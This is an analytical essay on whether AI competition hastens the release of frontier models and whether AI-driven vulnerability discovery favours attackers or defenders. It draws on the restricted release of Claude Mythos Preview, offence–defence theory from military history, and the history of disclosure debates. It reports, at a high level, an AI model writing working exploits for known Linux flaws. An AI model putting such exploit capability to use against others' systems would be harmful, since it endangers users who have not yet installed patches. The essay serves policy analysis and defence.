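# The AI race and offensive cyber: whether competition speeds release, and whether attackers or defenders gain

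## The two questions and the terms they need

The few companies that train the most capable AI models, called frontier developers or labs, compete for customers and investment. Their models have become good at finding software flaws that let intruders break in. This makes the models a dual-use technology, useful both to people who attack computer systems and to people who protect them. For this reason, on 7 April 2026 one lab, Anthropic, withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model to about 50 organisations that could use it to repair important software. Rivals were building similar models. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities,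 said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that he expected other companies to release them within six to 18 months. The case raises two questions. The first is whether competition shortens the time between building a model and releasing it, since a company that waits may lose its lead to a rival. The second is whether attackers or defenders gain when such a capability arrives sooner.

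The April decision settles neither question. Graham also told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so there was no launch date to postpone. Anthropic said in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on catastrophic risk, did not require the restriction. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) at first reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was staggering the release of its next model in the same way, but the corrected story concerned a separate security product for selected partners.

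### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. Flaws can go unnoticed for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. In 1998, its programmers added a feature to the code that handles network traffic and made a mistake that let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The mistake came to light only when Mythos Preview found it.

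When someone well-meaning finds a flaw, they report it to the software's maker. The maker's programmers write a fix, or patch, check that it closes the hole without breaking anything else, and publish it. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the patch, and their machines stay vulnerable until they do. Patch adoption, the share of affected machines that have the patch, grows slowly. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses an average of about 63 days for remedying a known flaw in the software sector, a figure from the security firm Edgescan.

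An attacker finds a flaw, writes an exploit and uses it. Unlike a defender, he doesn't have to check that his code leaves the victim's other systems working, or wait for users to restart their computers. AI may widen this difference because it can speed up some steps more than others. A machine can search for flaws continuously, but installing patches requires teams to coordinate and avoid breaking running systems. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) therefore counts patching among the tasks that are hard to speed up.

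To offset the attacker's shorter path, researchers practise coordinated disclosure, telling the maker about a flaw first and the public only after a set period, usually 90 days. (Anthropic allows up to 45 more days for flaws its model finds.) Landolt and colleagues say this works when attackers do not already know the flaw, the maker can patch it before someone else finds it, and users have time to install the published patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. A flaw that attackers know or use before the maker has a fix is called a zero-day. Carlini and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any previously unknown flaw.

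The last condition exists because a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, which endangers anyone who hasn't installed it yet. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, a technique called diffing, and the few lines that differ show where the mistake was and often what it was. Security researchers call a flaw that is public and patched but still open on many machines an N-day. Carlini and colleagues, who call the patch "a roadmap to the bug", tested how well their model, Mythos Preview, could exploit such flaws. They gave it a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux. It picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One exploit took half a day and cost less than $1,000, while the same job used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. This is a developer's account of its own product, but the two exploits it describes in detail concern public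 flaws, so outsiders can examine the method.

Finding more flaws does not by itself make anyone safer. When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Part of the delay came from Anthropic, which had people check the most serious reports before sending them to avoid overwhelming volunteer programmers with unverified claims.

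### Three meanings of the offence–defence balance

The idea of an offence–defence balance comes from military strategy and international relations, where analysts used it to assess how likely states were to fight (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024, *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*). It compares the cost or ease of attacking with that of defending, for given parties and goals. For example, a large bank and a rural hospital may run the same software but have very different chances of stopping an attack, and stealing a file is a different goal from shutting down a power station.

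Writers use the phrase in three senses. Most often they mean relative cost, which is what an attacker must spend to get in compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The familiar argument that attackers need one way in while defenders must secure every entry point, which the National Academies repeat, is about relative cost. Other writers mean the advantage of striking first, or how much a party loses by waiting. Still others mean the total harm to everyone. Corsi and colleagues use this third sense when they ask how a model's release affects society as a whole.

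These measures can differ so much that two people who agree on every number could still disagree about whether a tool "favours defence". Suppose a usable flaw in a mail-server program costs $100,000 to find, for both an attacker and the program's maker. Three criminal groups can afford that, and each breaks into 100 customers a year. Then an AI tool cuts the cost to $10,000 for attackers and to $2,000 for the maker, which has better access to the code. The tool favours defence on relative cost, since attackers now pay five times what the maker pays. But 50 groups can afford $10,000, and even if quicker fixes hold each of them to 20 break-ins, the yearly total rises from 300 to 1,000. Attackers also have less reason to save an exploit for a better occasion, because they know the maker will probably find the same flaw within weeks.

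### Why a rival might hasten a release

Racing pressure is the incentive to develop or release sooner, or to test less, because a rival may get there first. Pacing means developing more slowly than one could, so that safety work or defences can catch up. A simple game is the usual way to explain why companies race even when all of them would prefer to pace. Companies A and B each have a finished model and must either keep testing it or release it now. Higher numbers mean a better result for the company.

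| | B keeps testing | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps testing** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by releasing whether B keeps testing (4 against 3) or releases (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both release and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

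The table describes real companies only if being first is worth a lot. If customers move easily to whichever model is better next month, the payoff of 4 for being first might be only 2.5, and then a company whose rival keeps testing does best to keep testing too. It may still rush for fear that the rival won't wait, but a credible assurance from the rival would stop it. In the original table an assurance achieves nothing, because each company gains by breaking its word.

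For the race to be a trap, the harm from hurried releases also has to fall on the companies themselves. If it falls on hospitals and their patients instead, the two companies may be content with the outcome in which both release. In that case they are not trapped, and no agreement between them would be in their interest. Liability law or angry customers could make the companies bear some of the harm.

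The table also assumes that the companies choose once, at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. In practice, labs release new models every few months and watch one another's launches, so one lab can hold back for as long as the other does. Formal models of an AI race, which researchers have built since 2013, relax some of these assumptions.

Landolt and colleagues model the same choice for a single lab. The lab chooses *W*, the number of weeks during which only defenders may use a new model. Its payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed cost *c* for each week of delay, or *u*(*W*) − *cW*. As *c* rises, the best *W* falls in steps. Because the analysis includes no second lab, a competitor can enter it only as a higher *c*. This accounts for lost sales, but not for the possibility that the competitor releases a comparable model to everyone, which would end the waiting period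 whatever the first lab had decided.

### Forms of release

The table also treats release as all or nothing, but companies have more options. In a general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, which usually stays on computers the developer controls. A staged release widens access step by step. Corsi and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released to approved developers first. A restricted release goes only to chosen users, such as makers of widely used software, with no promise of wider access later. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download the model and run it without supervision. The developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its own servers, but it can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

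Developers differ in how they choose who gets a restricted release. Anthropic selected its first partners. A week later, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would extend its security programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, using identity checks to verify users. It kept its most permissive security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the programme's highest tier, and began with vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's roughly 40 organisations. OpenAI explained that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Wider access reaches more defenders, including small ones, but also gives impostors more chances to get in. Developers can also widen access later. In June, Anthropic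 added about 150 organisations, as it reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

These distinctions affect how one measures the speed of a release. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and outside partners officially had access by 7 April, which puts six weeks between first internal use and restricted release. There is no equivalent figure for general release, because the company never planned one for this version. Anyone who claims that labs now release faster than before therefore needs to say which kind of release they are counting.

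### Level, speed and gap

Arguments about who gains often conflate three properties of AI capability. The level is what a model can do at a given date. The speed is how fast that level rises. The gap is the difference between what one side can use and what the other can. When defenders are ahead, their head start is the time the gap lasts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Anthropic's model as a step up from earlier models, at a time when performance was already improving rapidly. These findings concern level and speed but not the gap, which depends on who has the model.

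Landolt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that gives each step towards a patch or an exploit a chance of success per week. A step with chance *p* takes 1/*p* weeks on average. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, their rates imply that an attacker without a patch to work from needs about 39 weeks to reach a working exploit, and a defender needs about 35 weeks to publish a fix. If both sides use Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven weeks and the defender about ten, so the attacker now finishes first. Installing the fix takes nine weeks in either case, because the model includes no way for AI to speed it up. In the paper's own simulations, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defenders' losses almost unchanged. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers were one generation behind,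 the frequency was 0.26 and the losses fell by more than a quarter.

These results illustrate a line of reasoning and are not real-world measurements. An AI model playing five different security experts estimated the success rates from test scores and other published evidence. The assumed adoption rate also favors defenders, because it treats an average of 63 days as the day on which every machine has the patch.

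Each property needs different evidence. Tests on fixed tasks measure the level, but the tests have limits, and the National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities. Measuring speed requires repeating comparable tests over years. Measuring the gap requires knowing who had access and when, how soon a rival or an open-weight model caught up, and how many machines were patched in the meantime. The gap also varies with the task. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, researchers at the security firm Aisle found that widely available models could already detect some of the same flaws, Axios reported. Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026). Defenders with early access could therefore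 have had little or no lead in finding some flaws, but a real lead in knowing which of them an attacker could use.

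## Who gained from earlier dual-use technologies, 1850 to 1990

The best-known account of how the offence–defence balance affects states is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis. He asked why states that only want to keep what they have still arm against each other. He attributed this to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut Germany off from its colonies and trade, so Germany had reason to worry whatever Britain intended.

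### Jervis's two variables

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

On the first point, he separates relative cost from the advantage of striking first. Suppose a state needs only 50 cents to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack it. One country adds $100 million of forces, its neighbour responds with $50 million, the first country adds $25 million, and the race ends after the two have spent about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, each response is larger than the last and the race continues until one country runs out of money. When striking first gives an advantage, even a peaceful government may attack in a crisis because it expects the other side to do so.

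When defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a peaceful state can buy only the defensive kind. Its neighbours can then see that it is peaceful, and they get a warning if it starts buying offensive weapons. Russia, for example, built its railways with a wider gauge than its neighbours used, which made it harder for any army, including its own, to cross the border by train. Few cases are so clear, and Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the wars, thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis agreed that many cases cannot be decided, but he counted forts as defensive because they cannot move, and weapons that rely on surprise as almost always offensive.

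Combining the two variables gives four situations:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Arms races, and pressure to strike first | A dilemma, but states can often find policies that leave all of them safe |
| **Weapons look different** | Aggression is possible, but it gives warning | Very stable |

Jervis thought that for most of history defenders had the advantage, but states could not easily tell whether a rival was arming for attack or defense. Europe before 1914 came close to a more dangerous situation, in which attackers have the advantage and a rival's intentions are just as hard to read. This was largely because its leaders believed that war favored the attacker.

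He also explained why some states feel more pressure to race. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but a state that one defeat would destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union lead for a while. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. The two sides disagreed about how bad it would be to come second, which is the payoff of 1 in the game between companies A and B.

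### Railways, 1866 to 1914

In April 1866, the Prussian chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, explained in *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria* how railways could make up for Prussia's smaller army. That summer he brought his troops to the front on five railway lines, while Austria had only one. Prussia won the decisive battle at Königgrätz on 3 July, less than three weeks after the fighting started. In 1870 the German states again assembled their armies faster than their enemy, this time France, and captured the French emperor within seven weeks.

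Austria and France also had railways, but Prussia had more lines to the front in 1866 and better plans in 1870. Prussia gained from these advantages over its opponents, so its successful attacks in both wars don't show that railways favour attack.

By 1914 every great power in continental Europe had railways and a timetable for mobilisation. Trains carried the German armies to the frontier, but beyond it most of the soldiers had to walk. The French, falling back along their own railways, moved troops by train from the east towards Paris in time to help stop the Germans at the Marne in September.

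Countries also raced each other to build railways. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about the borderlands of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommends building a railway there after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but it never mentions the possibility that neither would.

### Machine guns and artillery, then tanks

Machine guns and trenches gave defenders an overwhelming advantage in the First World War, and the Western Front hardly moved for years. Bismarck's quick victories had misled most European leaders into expecting another short, cheap war, in which whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation. Jervis argues that if governments had known in July 1914 how strong the defence would be, their armies would have rushed to their own trenches instead of towards the enemy. He contrasts the armies with the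 navies, which began the war by preparing to defend themselves because everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it foolish to attack a fleet in harbour.

After 1918 the British and French expected defence to keep its advantage. When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, they stayed behind their lines in the west. In May 1940 German armoured divisions broke through the Ardennes and reached the Channel in about ten days, and France signed an armistice in June. The French had plenty of tanks, some with thicker armour than the German ones, but they had spread many among the infantry. Many French tanks also lacked radios, whereas German crews could change their plans by radio as they advanced. Jervis cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought a concentrated French armoured reserve could have turned the breakthrough into a disaster for Germany.

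### Poison gas, 1915 to 1918

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical. The cloud drove French troops from several kilometres of the front. But the German command had regarded the attack as a trial and had too few reserves nearby to advance through the gap.

Allied soldiers improvised cloth masks within days of Germany's first chlorine attack in April 1915, and better masks with filters followed. Germany had gained little ground by September, when the British released chlorine at Loos and the wind blew some of it back over their own lines. In July 1917 the German army introduced mustard gas, which also burns the skin, so masks gave only partial protection against it. Even so, by the usual estimates, gas caused only about 1% of the war's military deaths.

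The attackers lost their advantage partly because armies could issue gas masks and order every soldier to carry one. Civilians near the front had no organisation that could do this for them.

### Nuclear weapons

Jervis argues that nuclear weapons can have much the same effect as making defence easier, even though no army has found a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. If enough of the victim's weapons survive to destroy the attacker in return, attacking makes no sense. Missiles on submarines are best suited to this kind of deterrence. They are hard to find and, in the 1970s, were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, so one side could add more without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

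Under the logic of nuclear deterrence, missile defences that protect a country's cities can serve offence, because they would let that country strike without fearing retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972, partly to prevent this.

The record supports only part of Jervis's expectation. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. But if the threat of retaliation made both safe, they had little military reason to keep building warheads, yet by the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 between them. *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (Lieber and Press) calls the persistence of such intense competition the central puzzle of the nuclear age. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) defends the theory but concedes that the evidence is mixed even in the nuclear case, and adds that wars involving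 smaller states remained frequent. Jervis had anticipated some of the competition, because both powers wanted to protect allies as well as their own territory, and other governments might read the number of missiles as a sign of resolve.

### The critics and the reply

Keir Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) examined railways, the new artillery and small arms of the nineteenth century, tanks and nuclear weapons. It concluded that technology can occasionally favour attack or defence, but that leaders' beliefs about this have little effect on whether they go to war. Jervis, by contrast, attributes much of the outbreak of war in 1914 to such beliefs. Lieber later expanded the argument into a book, which Damon Coletta reviewed in Strategic Studies Quarterly under the title *War and the Engineers*. According to the review, the book finds that defenders can use mobility too and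 that soldiers learn to survive heavier fire. Lieber argues that states compete because the balance of power offers them chances to gain influence.

Coletta objects that Lieber separates equipment from the way armies organise and use it. Lieber justifies this partly by assuming that powerful armies quickly find the best use for a new weapon. But the German army spent the years between the world wars reorganising and experimenting before it could fight as it did in 1940.

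Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of land warfare, argues that the doctrine by which an army uses its forces matters as much as their size or technology, according to *Military Power* (2005), a review of his book of that name. He also separates two ideas about technology. The Dupuy Institute, which studies the history of combat, explains that some theorists ask whether the weapons of a period favour the attacker, while others ask which side has the better weapons, whether it is attacking or defending. The trenches of 1915, which protected whoever was in them, are an example of the first idea, and Prussia's extra railway lines in 1866 are an example of the second.

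Several researchers have also tested offense-defense theory against statistical and historical evidence and concluded that it failed. Lynn-Jones lists these tests, which include James Fearon's 1997 paper *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* and work by Lieber and Biddle.

The theory's most determined defender is Stephen Van Evera, who holds that war is more likely when conquest is easy and that false beliefs about easy conquest are an urgent danger in themselves. His measure of how easy conquest is includes geography, doctrine, alliances and popular support for governments as well as weapons. He says the theory passes many tests on this measure, and he has challenged his critics to find mistakes in how he classified each period. They reply that a measure with so many ingredients can fit almost any outcome. According to Lynn-Jones, Van Evera found that before the Second World War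 Germany overrated its diplomatic chances as an attacker, while other countries overrated their military defences. He let the two errors cancel out and recorded beliefs in that period as close to reality, although nearly everyone had been wrong.

Lynn-Jones would give up the search for a single balance and study particular states and their reasons to expand. To assess technology alone, he imagines a yearly contest at an army training centre. The defending commander gets a fixed budget, and the attacker gets more and more money until he wins, say, 90 per cent of the time. The more money the attacker needs, the more that year's technology favours defence. Nobody can hold this contest for past years such as 1914, and it would hold constant the skill that Biddle considers so important.

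Easier attack may not make states worse off. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) uses a formal model of two states and historical examples to argue that a greater advantage for attack leads to better outcomes under certain conditions.

### Two races against a rival who was behind

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb. That fear helped start the American and British effort to build one first. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, but the Allies did not know this. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was still small and far from producing a weapon.

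The Allies kept working on the atomic bomb after learning that Germany had given up its own effort, even though a false belief about that effort had helped to start the race. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, after hearing the news, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and strengthening America's position towards the Soviet Union.

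In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles. American intelligence agencies predicted that he would soon have hundreds that could reach the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that a "missile gap" was opening in the Soviet Union's favour. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which meant the United States was ahead. Kennedy had already sped up missile production that spring, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev's bluff had made his country less safe because it encouraged a richer rival to build faster.

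Both races suggest that good information about a rival helps most if it arrives early. Once a government has factories, staff and new uses for the product, it has reasons to continue that no longer depend on the rival.

### What carries over to software

Jervis's second variable is hard to apply to software because makers and intruders can use the same program to search for flaws, so owning one reveals little about intentions. A zero-day exploit, however, fits his description of weapons that depend on surprise. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) mentions possible first-move advantages among current worries about cyber weapons. Biddle's point also applies to software. If two organisations have the same tools, the one with practised staff will get more out of them, as the Germans did with their tanks.

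The comparison with earlier technologies fails on copying, because a lead in those technologies depended on factories. Austria could not have built four more railway lines in the spring of 1866, and the atomic bomb took the United States years and about $2 billion. Someone with a working exploit can copy it at almost no cost and use it against thousands of victims. Anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy those too, so a single leak can erase a lead.

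Defenders can also copy their fixes. A correct patch removes the flaw from every machine that installs it, whereas a gas mask protected one soldier and left the gas as poisonous as before. No earlier defence in these cases could fix a weakness everywhere so cheaply. But a software maker usually can't give its users orders, as an army can its soldiers, and the two-month average for fixing a known flaw is far longer than the few days it took to get the first masks to soldiers at Ypres.

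## Public hacking tools and leaked exploits, 1988 to 2017

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the internet. It destroyed no files, but Morris had misjudged how often it would copy itself onto machines that already had it, and the copies piled up until the machines could do nothing else. The usual estimate, which began as a rough guess, is that the worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 or so computers then online. Programmers at Berkeley and other universities analyzed it overnight and had fixes ready within about a day. Many administrators couldn't get the fixes, which were sent over the network, because they had disconnected to protect themselves.

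Morris is the worm's only known user, and the changes that followed mostly helped defenders. Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, where anyone could report a break-in or a flaw. Other organisations set up similar teams, and in 1990 several of them founded FIRST, a forum for sharing warnings. CERT passed reports of flaws to the software's makers and kept the details private while they worked on a fix. Some makers took so long that researchers lost patience and, during the 1990s, started mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where they published flaws, sometimes with instructions for exploiting them.

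### SATAN and Metasploit

In April 1995 two security specialists, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, released SATAN, a free program that checked the computers on a network for well-known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Both administrators and intruders could use it to find vulnerable computers. The San Jose Mercury News compared the release to handing out rocket launchers at libraries and schools. Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over it.

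CERT warned administrators in advance about what SATAN would look for, and the US Energy Department's response team published a program that raised an alarm when somebody used SATAN against a network. The expected wave of break-ins never came, but many defenders also ignored the tool. In late 1996 Farmer checked about 2,200 websites, without breaking into any, and found serious weaknesses at more than 60% of the banks, newspapers, government offices and other prominent sites in his sample. He used an extended version of SATAN, so the owners could have found many of the same problems by running SATAN at any time in the previous year and a half.

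In 2003 the American researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free program that collected working exploits, so its users no longer had to write or adapt one for each flaw. Security professionals adopted it first, including the testers whom companies pay to break into their systems. Criminals and government hackers use it too, but nobody has a reliable count of either group.

The best evidence on how such tools affect the number of attacks predates Metasploit. Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) cites a study by Browne and colleagues, which found that intruders made fairly little use of a flaw when they had only a public description of it, and that break-ins rose dramatically once somebody released a tool. Most of Metasploit's exploits were for flaws that already had a patch, so it was most dangerous to organisations that were slow to install patches.

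### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program many random or damaged inputs and noting which ones make it crash. A crash is often the first sign of a flaw that an attacker could use. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, got the idea in 1988, when a thunderstorm put noise on his telephone connection to the university's computer and the stray characters crashed ordinary programs. In 1990, he and his colleagues reported that random input crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of the utility programs on the Unix systems they tested.

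Attackers and defenders both adopted fuzzing, but defenders have used it on a much larger scale. In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes important open-source programs on Google's computers. It reports each flaw privately to the program's maintainers and makes it public after 90 days, or sooner if they fix it. Google reported that by May 2025 the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Ordinary fuzzing found nearly all of these without help from AI models.

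However, the number of flaws fixed doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, and people who sell exploits can search where fuzzers do badly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, advises private exploit developers to look in the most complex parts of a program, which one researcher described to Ablon and Bogart as "the most annoying".

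### Encryption

Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. American companies therefore sold weaker versions abroad, typically with 40-bit secret keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, took eight days on spare computers to find the key to a message that someone had posted as a challenge. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so finding one of the 128-bit keys that Netscape offered its American customers would have taken more than a trillion trillion years at the same speed.

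Armies, diplomats and banks used strong encryption long before the public did. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting munitions, a legal category that then included strong encryption, and dropped the case in January 1996. Later that year the government took commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in 2000 it lifted most of the remaining export limits.

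Since then, the heaviest users of encryption have been ordinary people, who rarely notice it. Browsers encrypt passwords and card numbers, and Google reports that more than nine in ten pages people load in Chrome are now encrypted. Criminals also use encryption to hide their messages and lock victims' files for ransom, and police forces complain that they can no longer read evidence. Encryption differs from an exploit, however, because it protects its user without weakening anyone, while an exploit works only because somebody else's software has a flaw.

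The export rules also left a lasting weakness. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. This exposed Americans as well as the foreigners the weak keys were meant for.

### Whether to publish flaws

Rescorla, an American security engineer, is better known for a more radical doubt about whether a well-meaning researcher who finds a new flaw should tell anyone at all. He circulated his paper in 2004, when researchers were arguing about whether to publish a flaw at once or wait for the maker's patch. Both camps assumed that finding flaws was worthwhile.

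Let *A* be the cost of the attacks that follow once the flaw and its patch are public, and *S* the cost of attacks by a small group that knows about the flaw while it is still secret. A researcher who reports the flaw brings about *A* for certain, because the announcement informs attackers and many users patch late. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw independently. If this happens with probability *p*, the secret attacks come first and the public ones follow when someone notices, so the expected cost is *p*(*S* + *A*). Reporting is better only if

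*p*(*S* + *A*) > *A*.

Suppose the public attacks would cost $10 million and the secret ones $2 million. Reporting the flaw lowers the expected cost only if the chance of rediscovery is above 83%. With a 10% chance, it does so only if the secret attacks would cost more than nine times as much as the public ones.

Rescorla had no direct measure of *p*, so he looked for signs that searchers were using up the supply of flaws. A second searcher will probably find the same flaws as the first if a program contains few of them, but probably won't if the number is practically endless. Rescorla used data from ICAT, a public database run by the US standards institute NIST, on Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. The rate of discovery did not clearly fall over time for any of these operating systems. He then dated 1,391 flaws by the release of the oldest affected version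 and grouped them by year. Only the flaws from 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery.

Pooling all the flaws exaggerates the decline, because recent programs cannot yet have old flaws. Even so, Rescorla puts the half-life in the pooled data at two and a half years in one passage and about three and a half in another, and the exponential curve he fitted implies 2.8 years.

Rescorla also considered the case in which attackers eventually find every flaw, so that *p* is 1. Keeping quiet about a flaw still delays the harm, and economists give later harm less weight than present harm. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting is therefore better only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more damage than discovery by a friendly researcher. He thought this unlikely, since by one estimate the flaws attackers keep secret leak within about a month, and patching takes much longer.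 He concluded that nobody could show that the search for flaws had a large enough benefit to justify the effort, though he did not claim to have proved it useless. He wanted more of that effort to go into faster patching, for example through automatic updates. Faster patching lowers *A*, which makes reporting more attractive.

His calculation leaves out the effect of publicity on software makers, for which he found no good data. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the maker's incentives. A public body such as CERT learns of a flaw and announces how long it will wait before publishing, and the maker decides when to release a patch. Hurrying costs the maker money, but its customers bear much of the damage from attacks, so without a deadline it takes longer than is best for society. But if the public body publishes immediately, every user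 is exposed before a patch exists. In the model, the best policy is a deadline somewhat shorter than the maker would choose. This result holds even when some users fail to install the patch.

An early empirical study by Arora and colleagues supports part of this. According to Ozment's summary in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), publishing vulnerabilities immediately made software makers more likely to release a patch, and quicker to do so. It also increased the number of attacks, so users could still have been worse off.

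CERT gave software makers 45 days to fix a flaw before making it public. Google's Project Zero, a team that has searched popular software for flaws since 2014, allowed 90 days and enforced the limit even against large companies. On 11 January 2015 it published flaws in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft had planned to fix them, as eWeek reported. Microsoft objected that this put customers at risk for the sake of two days. Google argued that holding every maker to the same deadline improves security.

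Landolt and colleagues describe a later model by Canann in which disclosure helps only if enough users still patch and zero-days are so cheap that attackers would strike even without disclosure.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

A deadline makes sense only if attackers may find the flaw while the maker is working on it, so Arora's model depends on rediscovery as much as Rescorla's does. In June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that others were often likely to find the same bugs he found. Rescorla replied that how far this was true was an open question that needed more study.

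Ozment, then at Cambridge, looked for flaws found independently by more than one person in Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes thank several people for reporting the same flaw. He checked with the finders, or in their published reports, that they had worked independently. Between 2002 and 2004, Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws, and at least 14 of these (7.7%) had two or three independent finders before the patch came out. He thought this refuted the idea that rediscovery is too rare to matter.

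It refutes that, but it doesn't settle whether Rescorla's inequality holds. In the example above, reporting is worthwhile only when *p* is above 83%, and *p* covers the whole life of the flaw, not just the months before a patch. Ozment also counted people who reported flaws to Microsoft, which leaves out attackers. His other evidence contradicts Rescorla more directly. In one version of the OpenBSD operating system, whose source code let him date each flaw precisely, the rate of discovery fell. Later work with more data confirmed the decline but showed that it started later and was slower than he first estimated.

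Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, using information from an organisation they call Busby. They think the collection is fairly representative of what a sophisticated government might own. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.39 to 8.84) before somebody published or fixed the flaw behind it. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted how long it would last. The Intercept (2017) noted that flaws did not disappear sooner if they were severe or in more widely available programs.

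The rediscovery rate depends heavily on the period measured. When the data were divided into one-year periods, outsiders typically found and published 5.76% of the flaws in Busby's stock. For 90-day periods the figure was 0.87%, and over the whole 14 years it was 40%. People who quote very different rates without naming the period can therefore be citing the same data.

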